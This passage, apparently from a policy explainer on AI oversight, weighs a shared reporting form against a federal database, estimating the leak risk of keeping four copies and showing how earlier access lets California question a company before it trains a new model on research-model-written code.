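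The common form leaves four copies to protect instead of one. If each office has a 2% chance of leaking its files in a year, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak is about 8%. Giving states access to a federal database carries some of this risk too, because files could leak through any state's login.

In this example, the common form lets California ask its question eight weeks earlier, which can matter a great deal in AI research. If the company planned to start training its next model on May 1 with code that the research model had written, a question in April would arrive before training began, but one in June would arrive six weeks after.
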